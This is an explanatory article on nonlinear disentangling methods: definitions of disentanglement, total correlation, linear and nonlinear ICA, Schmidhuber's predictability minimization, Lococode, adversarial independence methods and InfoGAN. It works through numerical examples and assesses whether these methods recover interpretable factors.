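# Nonlinear disentangling methods and whether they recover interpretable factors

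## What a disentangled representation is

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to train neural networks to describe each piece of data by its separate properties, with one number for each. A picture of an object, for example, might get one number for the object's size and another for its colour. Ordinary neural networks also turn their inputs into lists of numbers, but they usually spread each property over many numbers and mix many properties in each number. A list with one number per property should be easier for people to read and for other programs to build on. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) lists a 1992 paper by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber among the early work. The methods that made the subject popular (InfoGAN, β-VAE and FactorVAE) came between 2016 and 2018. Their designers wanted them to learn from raw data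 without labels. Kim and Mnih give mostly practical reasons for this: labelling takes human time, people label inconsistently, and they may leave out properties that are hard to identify by eye.

### Two codes for the same pictures

Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) released *dSprites*, a set of small synthetic pictures, as a "unit test" for disentangling. Each picture is 64 by 64 pixels and shows one white shape. Five properties vary: shape (square, ellipse or heart), scale (6 values), orientation (40), x-position (32) and y-position (32). A program drew every combination exactly once, producing 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 pictures. A property that differs between data points and helped to generate them is called a factor of variation. Researchers call the factors in dSprites ground-truth factors because the makers of the data chose them and so know what they are.

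Two codes describe only the position of one heart from this set. Code A records its x-position and y-position, while code B records the sum and difference of those two values.

| Picture | Code A (x, y) | Code B (x + y, x − y) |
|---|---|---|
| A heart | (0.2, 0.6) | (0.8, −0.4) |
| The same heart, moved along x | (0.4, 0.6) | (1.0, −0.2) |
| The same heart, moved along y | (0.2, 0.8) | (1.0, −0.6) |

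Code B preserves both x and y, since half the sum of its two numbers is x and half their difference is y. But a move along either axis changes both numbers in code B and only one in code A, so code B is entangled and code A is disentangled.

A representation, or code, is the list of numbers that a network produces from an input. Each number is one latent dimension. The encoder is the part of the network that produces the code, and the decoder turns a code back into a picture. Together they form an autoencoder, which training adjusts until the decoder's output resembles the encoder's input. The code is far shorter than the picture (ten numbers, say, against 4,096 pixels), so the network cannot simply copy the picture. A flexible decoder can draw the heart equally well from code A or code B, so reconstruction alone gives no reason to prefer one over the other. In a variational autoencoder,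 the encoder returns a probability distribution over codes, and the usual representation is the mean of that distribution. Every method that Locatello, Bauer and colleagues tested in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) is based on this kind of autoencoder.

Researchers use a latent traversal to see what a latent dimension does. They encode one picture, change one latent dimension in steps while holding the others fixed, and decode each step into a new picture. The heart slides sideways with code A and along a diagonal with code B. Kim and Mnih find traversals useful for spotting that a model has failed, but poor for ranking methods. A fair ranking would require looking at traversals from many starting pictures, at many points in training and over many random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices of a training run), and it would still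 be subjective. They add that traversals were the only option for data without known factors.

### The working definition and its rivals

Much of the vocabulary goes back to *Representation Learning*, by Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012). Their example is an ordinary photograph, in which light sources, object shapes and surface materials interact, so that a shadow can look like the edge of an object that isn't there. They wanted representations that separate these causes, and they distinguished this from the older goal of invariance. An invariant feature ignores some kind of variation, which is fine if that variation will never matter. Since nobody usually knows in advance what later tasks will need, they advised disentangling as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical.

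Kim and Mnih use a definition they credit to Bengio and colleagues: in a disentangled representation, a change in one dimension corresponds to a change in one factor of variation, and that dimension is relatively unaffected by changes in the other factors. They call this definition "simplistic". It doesn't allow for correlated factors, such as age and grey hair in photographs of faces, or for hierarchies, as when armrest height is a factor only for chairs that have armrests. It suits synthetic data with independent factors better than most realistic data. It also assumes that the representation has at least as many dimensions as there are factors. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of the features inside a large language model, names this assumption as a difference between the disentangling literature and its own approach, which expects more features than dimensions.

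Locatello and colleagues state the usual intuition the other way round, so that a change in one factor should change one dimension. A code that stored the x-position twice, in two separate dimensions, would satisfy Kim and Mnih's wording, since each dimension follows a single factor, but not this one, since moving the heart sideways would change two dimensions. Later work gives the two properties separate names. *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) defines modularity as each part of the code responding to only one factor, and compactness as each factor occupying as small a part of the code as possible. The code that stores the x-position twice is therefore modular but not compact. The paper also lists explicitness, which means that a classifier can read the factors off the code effectively.

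Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) argue in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* that compactness isn't essential. They start from transformations instead of factors. In their example, an object on a grid can step up, down, left or right, reappearing at the opposite side when it crosses an edge, and can also step around a circle of hues. Each kind of step changes only one aspect of the scene. Given a way of sorting the transformations into groups, a representation is disentangled if it splits into subspaces such that each group acts on only one subspace. A subspace may have several dimensions, so colour could be one hue number or three numbers for red, green and blue.

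This definition settles some cases that the simpler one leaves unclear. The rotation of a solid object has to stay together in one subspace, because turns about different axes do not act separately. A quarter turn about one axis followed by a quarter turn about another gives a different result from the same turns in the opposite order. The definition is also more permissive. Higgins and colleagues do not require the position subspaces to line up with particular axes, so code B passes, since sideways moves always shift it along one fixed direction and vertical moves along another. That may be enough for a program that can take weighted sums of the code, but a person who wants to read the dimensions one at a time needs the stricter version, one dimension per factor, which is the one in common use. Higgins and colleagues also take the sorting of transformations as given. They grant that a bad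 sorting could mix colour with position, and they leave the search for a natural one to later work.

### Independence, and how to measure it

Most methods aim for statistical independence between the dimensions of the code, because without labels they can't compare the code with the true factors. Two variables are independent if knowing the value of one gives no information about the other. In symbols, their joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities, p(z₁, z₂) = p(z₁)p(z₂). A code whose dimensions are all independent is called a factorial code. The reasoning is that if the true factors vary independently, a code that matches them will be factorial. The factors in dSprites vary independently because every combination occurs once. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018), another common test set, also contains every combination of its factors once. Its 480,000 images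 show coloured scenes of a single object, with 10 floor hues, 10 wall hues, 10 object hues, 8 scales, 4 shapes and 15 orientations.

Two variables can be uncorrelated without being independent, as in code B. Across dSprites, the sum x + y and the difference x − y are uncorrelated because x and y are independent and equally spread out. But the range of the difference depends on the sum. When the sum is 2, its maximum, both positions must be 1, so the difference must be 0. When the sum is near 1, the difference can be almost anywhere from −1 to 1. *Independent Component Analysis*, a tutorial by Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), gives a simpler example with the four equally likely points (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The two coordinates have zero correlation, but each carries information about the other.

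Mutual information measures this dependence as the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, with uncertainty measured as entropy. In the four-point example, the first coordinate is 0 half the time and 1 or −1 a quarter of the time each, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. Once the second coordinate is known, the first is either certain to be 0 or equally likely to be 1 or −1, and its average entropy falls to 0.5 bits. The mutual information is therefore 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

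Total correlation extends the idea to any number of variables. It is the divergence (specifically, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an average log-ratio of two probability distributions) between the joint distribution and the product of the separate ones, and it equals the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy:

TC(z) = H(z₁) + … + H(z_d) − H(z₁, …, z_d)

Total correlation is zero only if the variables are independent. For two variables, it equals mutual information. Take two Gaussian variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, whose correlation is 0.8. The formula reduces to −½ ln(1 − 0.8²) = −½ ln 0.36, or about 0.51 nats. That is less than the 0.69 nats for the four points, even though their correlation was zero.

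Three or more variables can be independent in pairs without being jointly independent. If a third variable records whether two fair coin tosses agree, any two of the three variables are independent, but any two determine the third, and the total correlation is 1 bit. A low total correlation also does not prove that a code is good. Kim and Mnih point out that an encoder that ignored the picture and returned random noise from a factorial distribution would have a total correlation of zero, but its code would carry no information about the data.

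### Linear independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a classical remedy for codes like B, where the mixing consists only of weighted sums. It assumes that each observed number is a weighted sum of hidden, independent sources. Hyvärinen and Oja explain it with two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different weighted sum of the two voices, x = As, and the listener knows neither the voices s nor the weights A. ICA looks for a matrix W that makes the entries of Wx independent. If the sources are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, this recovers the original voices up to their order, scale and sign. Those cannot be determined from the recordings. For example, making a voice twice as loud and halving its weights gives the same signal. Sources are called identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine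 them up to such harmless changes.

ICA rules out Gaussian sources because independent Gaussians, scaled to equal variance, have a joint distribution that rotation doesn't change. For other sources, ICA can use the central limit theorem, by which sums of independent variables tend towards a Gaussian. A mixture is therefore normally closer to Gaussian than its sources are, and ICA can find the sources by looking for the least Gaussian combinations. One measure of distance from a Gaussian is kurtosis, the average fourth power of a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, minus 3, which is zero for a Gaussian. Kurtosis is about −1.2 for a position spread evenly over its range, as in dSprites, and about −0.6 for either number in code B, rescaled to the same variance. Rotating the axes of code B until the kurtosis is as far from zero as possible recovers x and y.

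If the positions had been Gaussian, the kurtosis would be zero in every direction. The cloud of points would be round, and nothing in it would mark the original axes. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) turn this into a short proof in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. Once the data are standardised, only a rotation remains unknown. Independence places a condition on that rotation involving the second derivative of each source's log-density. For Gaussian sources this derivative is constant, so every rotation meets the condition. For non-Gaussian sources it varies from point to point, and only rotations that reorder the sources or flip their signs meet the condition.

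### What "nonlinear" adds, and three separate questions

Pixel values depend nonlinearly on an object's position. Averaging a picture of a white heart on the left with a picture of the same heart on the right gives two grey hearts, not one white heart in the middle. Bengio and colleagues doubted that a linear transformation could adequately relate the underlying factors to complex real-world data. Nonlinear methods therefore replace the matrix A with an arbitrary smooth, invertible function and use a neural network to undo it. *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka, 2023) explains that, because of this extra freedom, a nonlinear code can have fully independent dimensions and still mix the true factors.

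So it takes three questions to judge a learned code, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Are the latent dimensions independent? Total correlation answers this from the codes alone.
2. Do they match the ground-truth factors? Somebody has to know the factors, which is why so much testing uses synthetic pictures.
3. Can a person understand them? Neither of the other answers settles this. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* makes the point that disentanglement takes no account of the concepts people actually use.

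A small change to dSprites would make the answers differ. Suppose its makers had drawn the x- and y-positions from two independent Gaussian distributions of equal variance. The sum and difference of two such variables are independent, so code B would be factorial. It would still fail to match the ground-truth factors, because a sideways move would still change both numbers. A person looking at its traversals would probably have no trouble interpreting them, because each dimension would move the heart along one diagonal. Codes A and B would both have a total correlation of zero, so no test of independence could tell them apart.

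## Predictability minimization (Schmidhuber 1992)

Linear ICA cannot undo a nonlinear mixture, but a neural network might if its training pushes the latent dimensions towards independence. *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* (Schmidhuber, 1992) encourages independence with a second set of networks. Each latent dimension has a predictor, a small network that learns to guess that dimension's value from the values of all the others. Training adjusts the predictors to reduce their errors and the encoder to increase them. Ideally, no predictor ends up doing better than always guessing the average.

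### Barlow's aim and the three criteria

The goal came from the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who looked for factorial codes made of binary symbols with two colleagues in 1989. They thought such codes could help detect novelty, because if two symbols turned out to depend on each other, that would point to an undiscovered association. Schmidhuber added an example from vision. Neighbouring pixels of one object are correlated, while separate objects may move independently, so a factorial code of retinal images should give each object's position its own symbols.

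Barlow's group looked for the invertible code, one that allows exact reconstruction of the input, whose symbols had the smallest sum of individual entropies. All invertible codes for the same inputs have the same joint entropy, so the code with the smallest sum also has the lowest total correlation, meaning the least dependence among its symbols. But the group had only heuristic search procedures, and according to Schmidhuber, the neural methods of the time removed only linear dependence.

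Schmidhuber's own criteria for a code were that every unit (his word for a latent dimension) should output 0 or 1, that the code should be invertible, and that the units should be independent. He expressed independence by requiring the expected value of each unit, given the values of all the others, to equal its overall average. For a binary unit, the average is the probability of a 1, so this condition is equivalent to full independence. For real-valued units it is weaker, as Schmidhuber noted. The coordinates of the four points from the previous section, (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), meet the condition without being independent, since the average of one coordinate is 0 whatever the value of the other.

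### The objectives and the two passes

Let y_i be the output of unit i for input pattern x, ȳ_i its average over all patterns, P_i the output of the unit's predictor, and z a reconstruction of the input by an optional decoder. The sums over p include every presentation of a pattern in one round of training, or epoch.

| Quantity | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| E_i | ½ Σ_p (P_i − y_i)² | error of one predictor |
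| H | ½ Σ_i Σ_p (P_i − ȳ_i)² | how far the predictions depart from the plain averages |
| V | ½ Σ_i Σ_p (ȳ_i − y_i)² | variance of the units |
| I | ½ Σ_p ‖z − x‖² | reconstruction error |
| V_C | ½ Σ_i Σ_p (P_i − y_i)² | total error of all predictors |

Schmidhuber first combined three terms into a single objective, T = αV − βI − γH, which is to be maximized, with positive constants α, β and γ as weights. A high V favours binary outputs, a low I favours invertibility and a low H favours independence. However, V is largest when every unit is on half the time, while a factorial code for the given inputs may need units that are on, say, a third of the time. The terms then conflict, and the weights need tuning.

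His preferred version keeps only V_C, the sum of the predictors' errors E_i. If each predictor outputs the true average of its unit given the rest, the unit's variance splits into a part that the predictor explains and a part that it doesn't, so V = H + V_C. V_C can therefore replace the other terms, since raising V_C = V − H rewards variance and penalizes predictability with fixed and equal weights. This version also drops the decoder. Two units that carry the same information predict each other perfectly and add nothing to V_C, so raising V_C favors units that carry different information.

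Training alternates between two passes:

1. The predictors learn. The encoder stays fixed while gradient descent changes the predictors' weights to reduce each E_i. In the off-line experiments this pass lasted five epochs.
2. The encoder learns. The predictors stay fixed while gradient ascent changes the encoder's weights to increase V_C. The error signal passes backwards through the predictors to the units and from there into the encoder.

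An on-line version picks one pattern at random and updates the predictors and the encoder at the same time. Both use V_C, so the method computes its gradient once and flips the sign for one of them. Schmidhuber warned that simultaneous updates could make training unstable, but they caused no major problems in his small experiments, where the predictors learned ten times faster than the encoder.

The predictors also need hidden layers. Take three binary units, where the third is 1 exactly when the first two differ (exclusive-or, or XOR) and all four combinations of the first two are equally likely. As with the coin tosses in the previous section, any two units determine the third, but no single unit gives information about another. The best linear predictor always outputs ½. Its squared error is ¼ for every unit and pattern, so V_C over the four patterns is ½ × 3 × 4 × ¼ = 1.5 for this redundant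 code. A factorial code with two independent units and a third that never changes scores only 1, so training with linear predictors would favour the redundant code. A predictor with a hidden layer can learn the XOR relation, which lowers the redundant code's score to 0 and leaves the factorial code's at 1.

### The conjecture, and an example with four patterns

Schmidhuber conjectured that maximizing V_C alone is enough. He called a code quasi-binary if each unit is either binary or constant. His conjecture is that if the inputs have a quasi-binary factorial code, such a code gives the highest V_C of all codes, including real-valued ones. He had justified this for certain special cases in a longer 1991 report but left the general case unproven.

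Schmidhuber illustrates the score with four patterns that occur with probabilities 1/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9. An epoch of nine presentations therefore contains them once, twice, twice and four times, respectively.

| Pattern | Presentations | Factorial code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| b | 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| c | 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| d | 4 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

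In the factorial code, each unit is 1 in three of the nine presentations, independently of the other unit, so the best prediction is always 1/3. The squared errors for each unit add up to 3 × (2/3)² + 6 × (1/3)² = 2, and half the sum over both units gives V_C = 2.

In the mixed code, the best prediction for the first unit is 4/5 when the second is 1 and 1/2 when the second is 0. The squared errors sum to 0.8 and 1. For the second unit, the best predictions are 1/3 when the first is 0 and 2/3 when the first is 1, and the squared errors sum to 2/3 and 4/3. The four sums total 3.8, and V_C is half of that, 1.9.

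The two codes have similar scores but represent the patterns differently. One can think of the patterns as combinations of two independent properties, each present a third of the time. The factorial code encodes each property in its own unit. In the mixed code, the first unit encodes whether the second property is absent, and the second unit encodes whether the two properties agree. The mixed code scores only 5% lower, even though its second unit follows neither property. Its total correlation is also small, about 0.07 bits. Schmidhuber took the narrow gap as a sign that gradient ascent can settle on a local maximum very close to the best score, so a high final V_C is poor evidence that a run has found the factorial code. His remedy was to restart from different initial weights and keep the best result.

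In the same example, the mixed code has more variance than the factorial one (V is 2.11 against 2) but is also more predictable (H is 0.21 against 0). It scores lower under V_C = V − H, but would score higher under the earlier objective with α = 1 and γ below about 0.53. A proof of the conjecture must show that, at equal weights, such a gain in variance never outweighs the added predictability. The equation V_C = V − H does not show this by itself. In *Unsupervised Minimax*, Schmidhuber (2019) refers to a proof that Dayan, Zemel and Pouget communicated to him in 1992. According to him, it shows that the encoder's objective peaks when the units have maximal variance and their predictions stay closest to the plain averages, but it covers only binary factorial codes. Even a full proof would apply only to the best possible code, which training may not reach. Schmidhuber suspected in 1992 that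 finding factorial codes might be NP-hard, in which case no gradient method could always succeed.

### The toy experiments

All the 1992 experiments used V_C alone, with small three-layer networks. Schmidhuber called the experiments toy ones, meant as illustrations. Inputs were either local, where each pattern switches on only its own input line, or distributed, where the input is a binary number. The table gives the number of runs, out of 10 in each row, that found a factorial code.

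| Patterns | Units | Training | Input format | Factorial codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, equally likely | 2 | off-line | local | 8 |
| 4, equally likely | 2 | on-line | distributed | 10 |
| 16, equally likely | 4 | off-line | local | 1 |
| 16, equally likely | 4 | on-line | distributed | 9 |
| 4, equally likely | 3 | off-line | local | 7 |
| 4, equally likely | 4 | off-line | local | 5 |
| 4, equally likely | 4 | on-line | distributed | 10 |
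| 4, unequal | 2 | off-line | distributed | 7 |
| 4, unequal | 3 | off-line | distributed | 9 |

When the network had more units than it needed, the successful runs left the surplus units constant across all inputs. A constant unit is independent of everything, so the code can still be factorial with surplus units. Schmidhuber described this as Occam's razor, since the method finds the smallest sufficient number of units without a separate term for minimizing it. In the unsuccessful runs with surplus units, the code was still invertible but used more units than necessary.

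The nine unsuccessful off-line runs with 16 patterns failed only partially. Four produced 15 different codes, so only two patterns shared a code. Three produced 13 codes, and two produced 12.

In the distributed rows, where the counts are high, the input was already a factorial code, so a network could succeed by copying it. When all binary numbers of a given length are equally likely, their digits are independent. The unequal patterns also had independent digits, each equal to 1 two thirds of the time. Copying would not work with the local format, where the counts were 8 and 1 when the number of units was exactly right, and success fell below 50% with unequal patterns. The single success in 10 is the better guide to how the method fared when it had to construct a code of four units, although the comparison isn't clean because most distributed runs also used on-line training.

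The experiments did not test whether the units mean anything to people. The abstract describes units that filter "abstract concepts" out of the input, but "concepts" there means only features that are statistically independent of each other. Patterns in the local format have no size, colour or position that a unit could match. Their factorial code is also not unique. For four equally likely patterns, all 24 ways of assigning the four two-digit codes are factorial. Of the three questions from the previous section, the 1992 results address only the one about independence.

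### Edge detectors and the bars problem

Four years later, Schmidhuber, Eldracher and Foltin (1996) conceded in *Semilinear Predictability Minimization Produces Well-Known Feature Detectors* that the method had not yet had any serious practical applications. They applied a simpler version to photographs of real scenes, using semilinear units, which pass a weighted sum of their inputs through a squashing function. Without labels and with little preprocessing, the units became detectors for edges at particular angles and for dark spots on bright surroundings, both known to neuroscientists from the visual system.

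These units are interpretable in a modest sense, because a person can recognise an edge detector at a glance. But an edge is a local feature, and many edges make up one object, so no single unit gives the object's size or position. The adversarial training was also not essential. *The 'Independent Components' of natural scenes are edge filters* (1997) reports similar filters from linear ICA and notes their resemblance to the receptive fields of simple cells in the visual cortex. The detectors probably reflect the statistics of natural images more than any particular method of removing dependence.

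Schmidhuber's next approach, low-complexity coding and decoding (Lococode), had no explicit independence objective. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1998), in *Feature extraction through LOCOCODE*, trained an autoencoder with weights that need as few bits as possible to describe. Low-precision weights and unused units shorten the description, so the method reduces precision and prunes units where it can. The kind of code it produces depends on the inputs. For eight equally likely patterns with values of 0.2 and 0.8, it found a factorial code of three binary units in 7 of 10 trials. With values of 0 and 1 and more hidden units, it mostly gave each pattern its own unit. These units are highly dependent, because when one is on, the rest are off, but they are simple to compute.

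Lococode also recovered the factors in a test where they were known. Each picture was a grid of 5 by 5 pixels on which any of ten bars, five horizontal and five vertical, appeared independently with probability 1/5. The mixture is nonlinear because brightness doesn't add up where bars cross. The network started with 25 hidden units and pruned 15, and each of the remaining ten responded to one bar. *LOCOCODE Performs Nonlinear ICA Without Knowing the Number of Sources* compares Lococode with linear ICA and principal component analysis, which looks for uncorrelated directions of large variance, on a version with varying brightness and added noise. Linear ICA separated the bars poorly even though it was given the correct number of sources, and principal component analysis did not find them. Yet all three methods reconstructed the pictures about equally well with ten components (errors of 1.05,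 1.02 and 1.03).

This is evidence of a match with ground-truth factors, which the 1992 experiments lacked. It depends on the extra assumption that a few simple causes produced each picture, which the bars fit very well.

### Opponents for real-valued codes

Most later methods use real-valued codes, where equal averages no longer guarantee independence. The original method gives some protection against this by pushing units towards 0 and 1. The four points from the start of this section have a V_C of 0.5 when rescaled to fit between 0 and 1, compared with 1 for a binary factorial code of four equally likely patterns. A method loses this protection if it lets the units take any value or rescales them all to the same variance.

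Brakel and Bengio (2017), in *Learning Independent Features with Adversarial Nets for Non-linear ICA*, replaced the predictors with a network trained to distinguish the encoder's whole codes from artificial ones whose dimensions are independent by construction. One way to make an artificial code is to take each dimension's value from a different data point, which preserves each dimension's distribution but removes any dependence between dimensions. With the four points, for instance, this would often produce (0, 0) or (1, 1), which never occur among the real codes, so the network could tell the two sets apart. If the encoder's codes become indistinguishable from the artificial ones, their dimensions are independent. Brakel and Bengio report success on both linear and nonlinear ICA problems. FactorVAE later used the same comparison.

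De Plaen, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Dependence Minimization*, regard that training as unstable and return to predictors. They add a probe network that transforms each dimension, and the predictor predicts the transformed value. For the four points, a probe that squares its input would reveal the dependence, because the two squares always add up to 1. The probes and predictors learn together to minimize the prediction error, while the encoder learns to maximize it. De Plaen and colleagues prove that, with networks of unlimited capacity and probe outputs of fixed variance, the encoder reaches its optimum exactly when all dimensions are mutually independent.

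Their example of where the older method fails is less convincing than the four points. In it, one variable is uniformly distributed between 1 and 2 and sets the spread of a second variable centred on 0. The first variable doesn't help to predict the second, but a large value of the second makes a large value of the first more likely, so the predictor for the first variable would still pick up the dependence.

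Independence alone may still be of little use. De Plaen and colleagues trained a network to classify synthetic objects by shape, with and without their penalty, then tested how well a simple classifier could predict other properties from the codes. With the penalty, accuracy rose from 16.4% to 98.9% for colour and from 25.0% to 81.8% for texture, but stayed at 36% for the number of objects. The codes kept more of the factors, but the test used the whole code, so it doesn't show whether any one dimension stood for colour. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their codes had the lowest dependence of the methods compared and an accuracy of 65.3%, ten points below the best. They also concede that the optimum is not unique, and that the method might split a single number from 1 to 16 across four binary dimensions.

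Zollikofer, Egressy and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Pairwise Correlations*, found a more practical obstacle. They added predictability minimization to a method that learns from unlabelled photographs by giving similar codes to altered copies of the same picture. With a linear predictor, the codes gave 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a test set of small pictures in ten classes. A three-layer predictor lowered this to 86.7%, and on the harder CIFAR-100 it lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 47.7%. The nonlinear predictors should have removed more dependence, as in the XOR case, but they removed less. Their poor results may therefore reflect the difficulty of training two networks against each other more than the value of nonlinear independence.

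### The comparison with generative adversarial networks

Training of this kind became widespread with the generative adversarial network (GAN). One network, the generator, turns random numbers into artificial data, and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish this data from real data. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) describes this as a minimax game, in which one side maximizes the quantity that the other minimizes. The paper also claims that predictability minimization is not such a game and only serves as a regularizer, an additional pressure on a network with another task. Schmidhuber rejected this claim in 2019.

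He is right on the narrow point. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, defines a minimax game as one in which the players' costs always add up to zero. With V_C alone, the predictors' cost is V_C and the encoder's is −V_C. All the 1992 experiments used this form, with no other task. The earlier objective with V, I and H does not meet the definition because the predictors don't minimize all of its terms. Other researchers also credit Schmidhuber with the general idea. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015) traces the adversarial approach to his 1991 report, as far as its authors know.

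Predictability minimization introduced the idea before GANs, but by Schmidhuber's own account, no publication on it used it to generate data, although attaching a decoder to a factorial code would make that possible. The form it shares with GANs also does not guarantee that training succeeds. The *Tutorial* points out that the convergence proof for GANs assumes direct changes to the two functions, so it does not apply to real training, which changes the weights of neural networks.

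Predictability minimization starts from data and has to make the dimensions of its code independent. Schmidhuber also describes how a GAN can work in the opposite direction, by learning to turn a random code whose dimensions are independent by design into data. An encoder then learns to recover the code from the generated data. He names InfoGAN as an example and leaves open which direction is easier to train.

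## InfoGAN and related image generators

In a generative adversarial network (GAN) for pictures, the generator G turns random numbers z into a picture G(z), and the discriminator D returns the probability that a picture is real. Training adjusts D to raise the following quantity and G to lower it:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real pictures x and the second is over random inputs z. For any fixed generator, the best discriminator returns p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)), which compares how common x is among real pictures and among generated ones. If the two distributions are the same, this is ½ for every picture, and the discriminator does no better than chance. Nothing in V constrains how the generator uses z, so each random number may influence every property of the picture.

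*InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) splits the generator's input into plain noise, z, and a short code, c, whose entries are independent of each other and should each control one factor of variation. Since an ordinary GAN could ignore c, *InfoGAN* also rewards the generator for high mutual information between c and the generated image.

### The lower bound and the network Q

Let x = G(z, c) be the generated image. The mutual information between c and x is hard to compute, so InfoGAN maximizes a lower bound on it.

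1. By definition, I(c; x) = H(c) − H(c|x). The first term is constant because the designer fixes the distribution of c.
2. The second term is H(c|x) = −E[log P(c|x)], where P(c|x) is the true probability of a code given the picture. Computing P would mean inverting the generator.
3. Let Q(c|x) be any other distribution over codes. Then E[log P(c|x)] = E[log Q(c|x)] + E[KL(P‖Q)], where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative.
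4. Dropping the divergence gives L = E[log Q(c|x)] + H(c) ≤ I(c; x).

L is easy to estimate by drawing c and z, generating the picture and checking how much probability Q gives to the drawn c. Q is a neural network that shares almost all its layers with the discriminator, so it adds little computation. Training minimizes V(D, G) − λL over G and Q and maximizes it over D, where λ is the weight of L. The closer Q comes to P, the smaller the gap between L and the mutual information.

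With a single code of ten equally likely categories, H(c) is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. If Q always gave the correct category a probability of 0.9, L would be 2.30 + ln 0.9, or about 2.20. L reaches 2.30 only if Q always gives the correct category a probability of 1.

### The experiments

Chen and colleagues first trained InfoGAN on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. With one ten-way code, L quickly rose to its maximum of 2.30. When they trained Q alongside an ordinary GAN without the reward, L stayed low.

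InfoGAN used one ten-way code, two continuous codes drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and 62 noise variables to generate images of digits. Changing the ten-way code mostly changed which digit appeared. After each category was matched to a digit, this code classified digits with a 5% error rate. The matching required labels, but the training did not. One continuous code captured the digit's rotation and the other its width, and both still had sensible effects when their range was extended to between −2 and 2.

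| Data | Factors that single codes followed |
|---|---|
| Computer-generated faces | horizontal pose, elevation, lighting, width of the face |
| Computer-generated chairs | rotation, width |
| Photographs of house numbers | lighting, digits next to the central one |
| CelebA (about 200,000 photographs of celebrities) | horizontal pose, glasses, hairstyle, emotion |

Apart from the 5% error rate, all the evidence that the codes follow factors comes from people looking at latent traversals. For each factor of the faces and chairs, Chen and colleagues show the one of five runs that looked most like earlier results from a supervised method. They also used different settings for different factors, with the weight λ on the continuous code set to 10 for chair rotation and 0.05 for chair width. So the pictures show that a code can learn either factor, but not that one trained network separated both.

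InfoGAN requires the designer to choose the number of codes, which of them are categorical, and how their values are distributed. Ten equally likely categories suit MNIST, whose ten digits are about equally common, but they suit CelebA less well. On CelebA, some categories of one code represented glasses, and another code divided the continuous rotation of the head into discrete steps.

The designer also makes the codes independent, so their total correlation is zero before training starts and is not evidence of what the network has learned. This guarantee covers only the codes that go into the generator. Codes for real pictures have to come from Q, and they are independent only if the generator imitates the data well and Q recovers c accurately.

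### What favours readable codes?

The mutual information between codes and images can be high even when one code controls several factors. Suppose one generator draws a heart at one of 32 × 32 positions, with one 32-way code for x and another for y. A second generator takes codes a and b and draws the heart at x = a and y = b − a, wrapping around at the edge. If each generator's codes are independent and uniform, so are x and y, and both generators produce the same distribution of pictures. In both, the picture determines the codes, so the mutual information is ln 1,024, or about 6.93 nats. But changing a in the second generator moves the heart both horizontally and vertically. Lin, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2019), in *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality*, make the same point about continuous codes, where even a fully entangled code can have infinite mutual information.

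The form of Q might favour the first generator. InfoGAN's Q is factored, so it gives each code a separate probability distribution and cannot express any link between them. This makes no difference if the picture determines the codes, because neither code is then uncertain. But suppose noise blurs the picture, leaving two neighbouring values possible for x and two for y, with all four combinations equally likely. A factored Q is still exact for the first generator. For the second, b = x + y, so the uncertainty about b is linked to the uncertainty about a. Because a factored Q cannot express that link, L falls ½ ln 2, or about 0.35 nats, below the mutual information. The factored form therefore favours the readable code only while the picture is ambiguous, and rewarding the generator for mutual information tends to remove that ambiguity.

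Partway through training, Lin and colleagues replaced the factored Q with one that could represent dependencies between the codes. The disentanglement score fell to 0.2, the lowest possible value for five codes. But training also became unstable and stopped early with a numerical failure, so the drop may have had little to do with factoring. They also say that the original InfoGAN fixed the variance of Q at 1 for continuous codes, whereas the appendix to *InfoGAN* describes a Q with learned standard deviations.

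The choice of code types probably matters more. When Kim and Mnih repeated the MNIST experiment with two categories instead of ten, much more of the digit's identity moved into the continuous codes. Adding a third continuous code had a similar effect. In five randomly chosen runs with the original codes, the digit still changed along the continuous traversals, and some categories produced the same digits as others. Changing only the noise z often changed the digit too, although z was supposed to carry nothing meaningful.

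### The dSprites test and better-tuned versions

Kim and Mnih also found that the original InfoGAN eventually broke down in every MNIST run, with the discriminator classifying every picture as real. For dSprites, they therefore used InfoWGAN-GP, which replaces the discriminator's probability with an unrestricted score and adds a penalty when that score changes too steeply between real and generated pictures. They gave it four continuous codes and one three-way code to match the four numerical factors and the three shapes. They searched over 11 values of λ (from 0 to 1), six numbers of noise variables (from 5 to 160), and two learning rates for each network, with 10 random seeds per setting.

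"Disentangling by Factorising" measured the results with two scores, including its own FactorVAE score, which is high if holding a factor fixed also keeps one particular dimension of the code nearly fixed. Both scores were low. In the best run, the model properly learned only scale. It encoded some information about position in the three-way categorical code, and parts of some traversals were blank. Using five continuous codes and no categorical code did not raise the scores.

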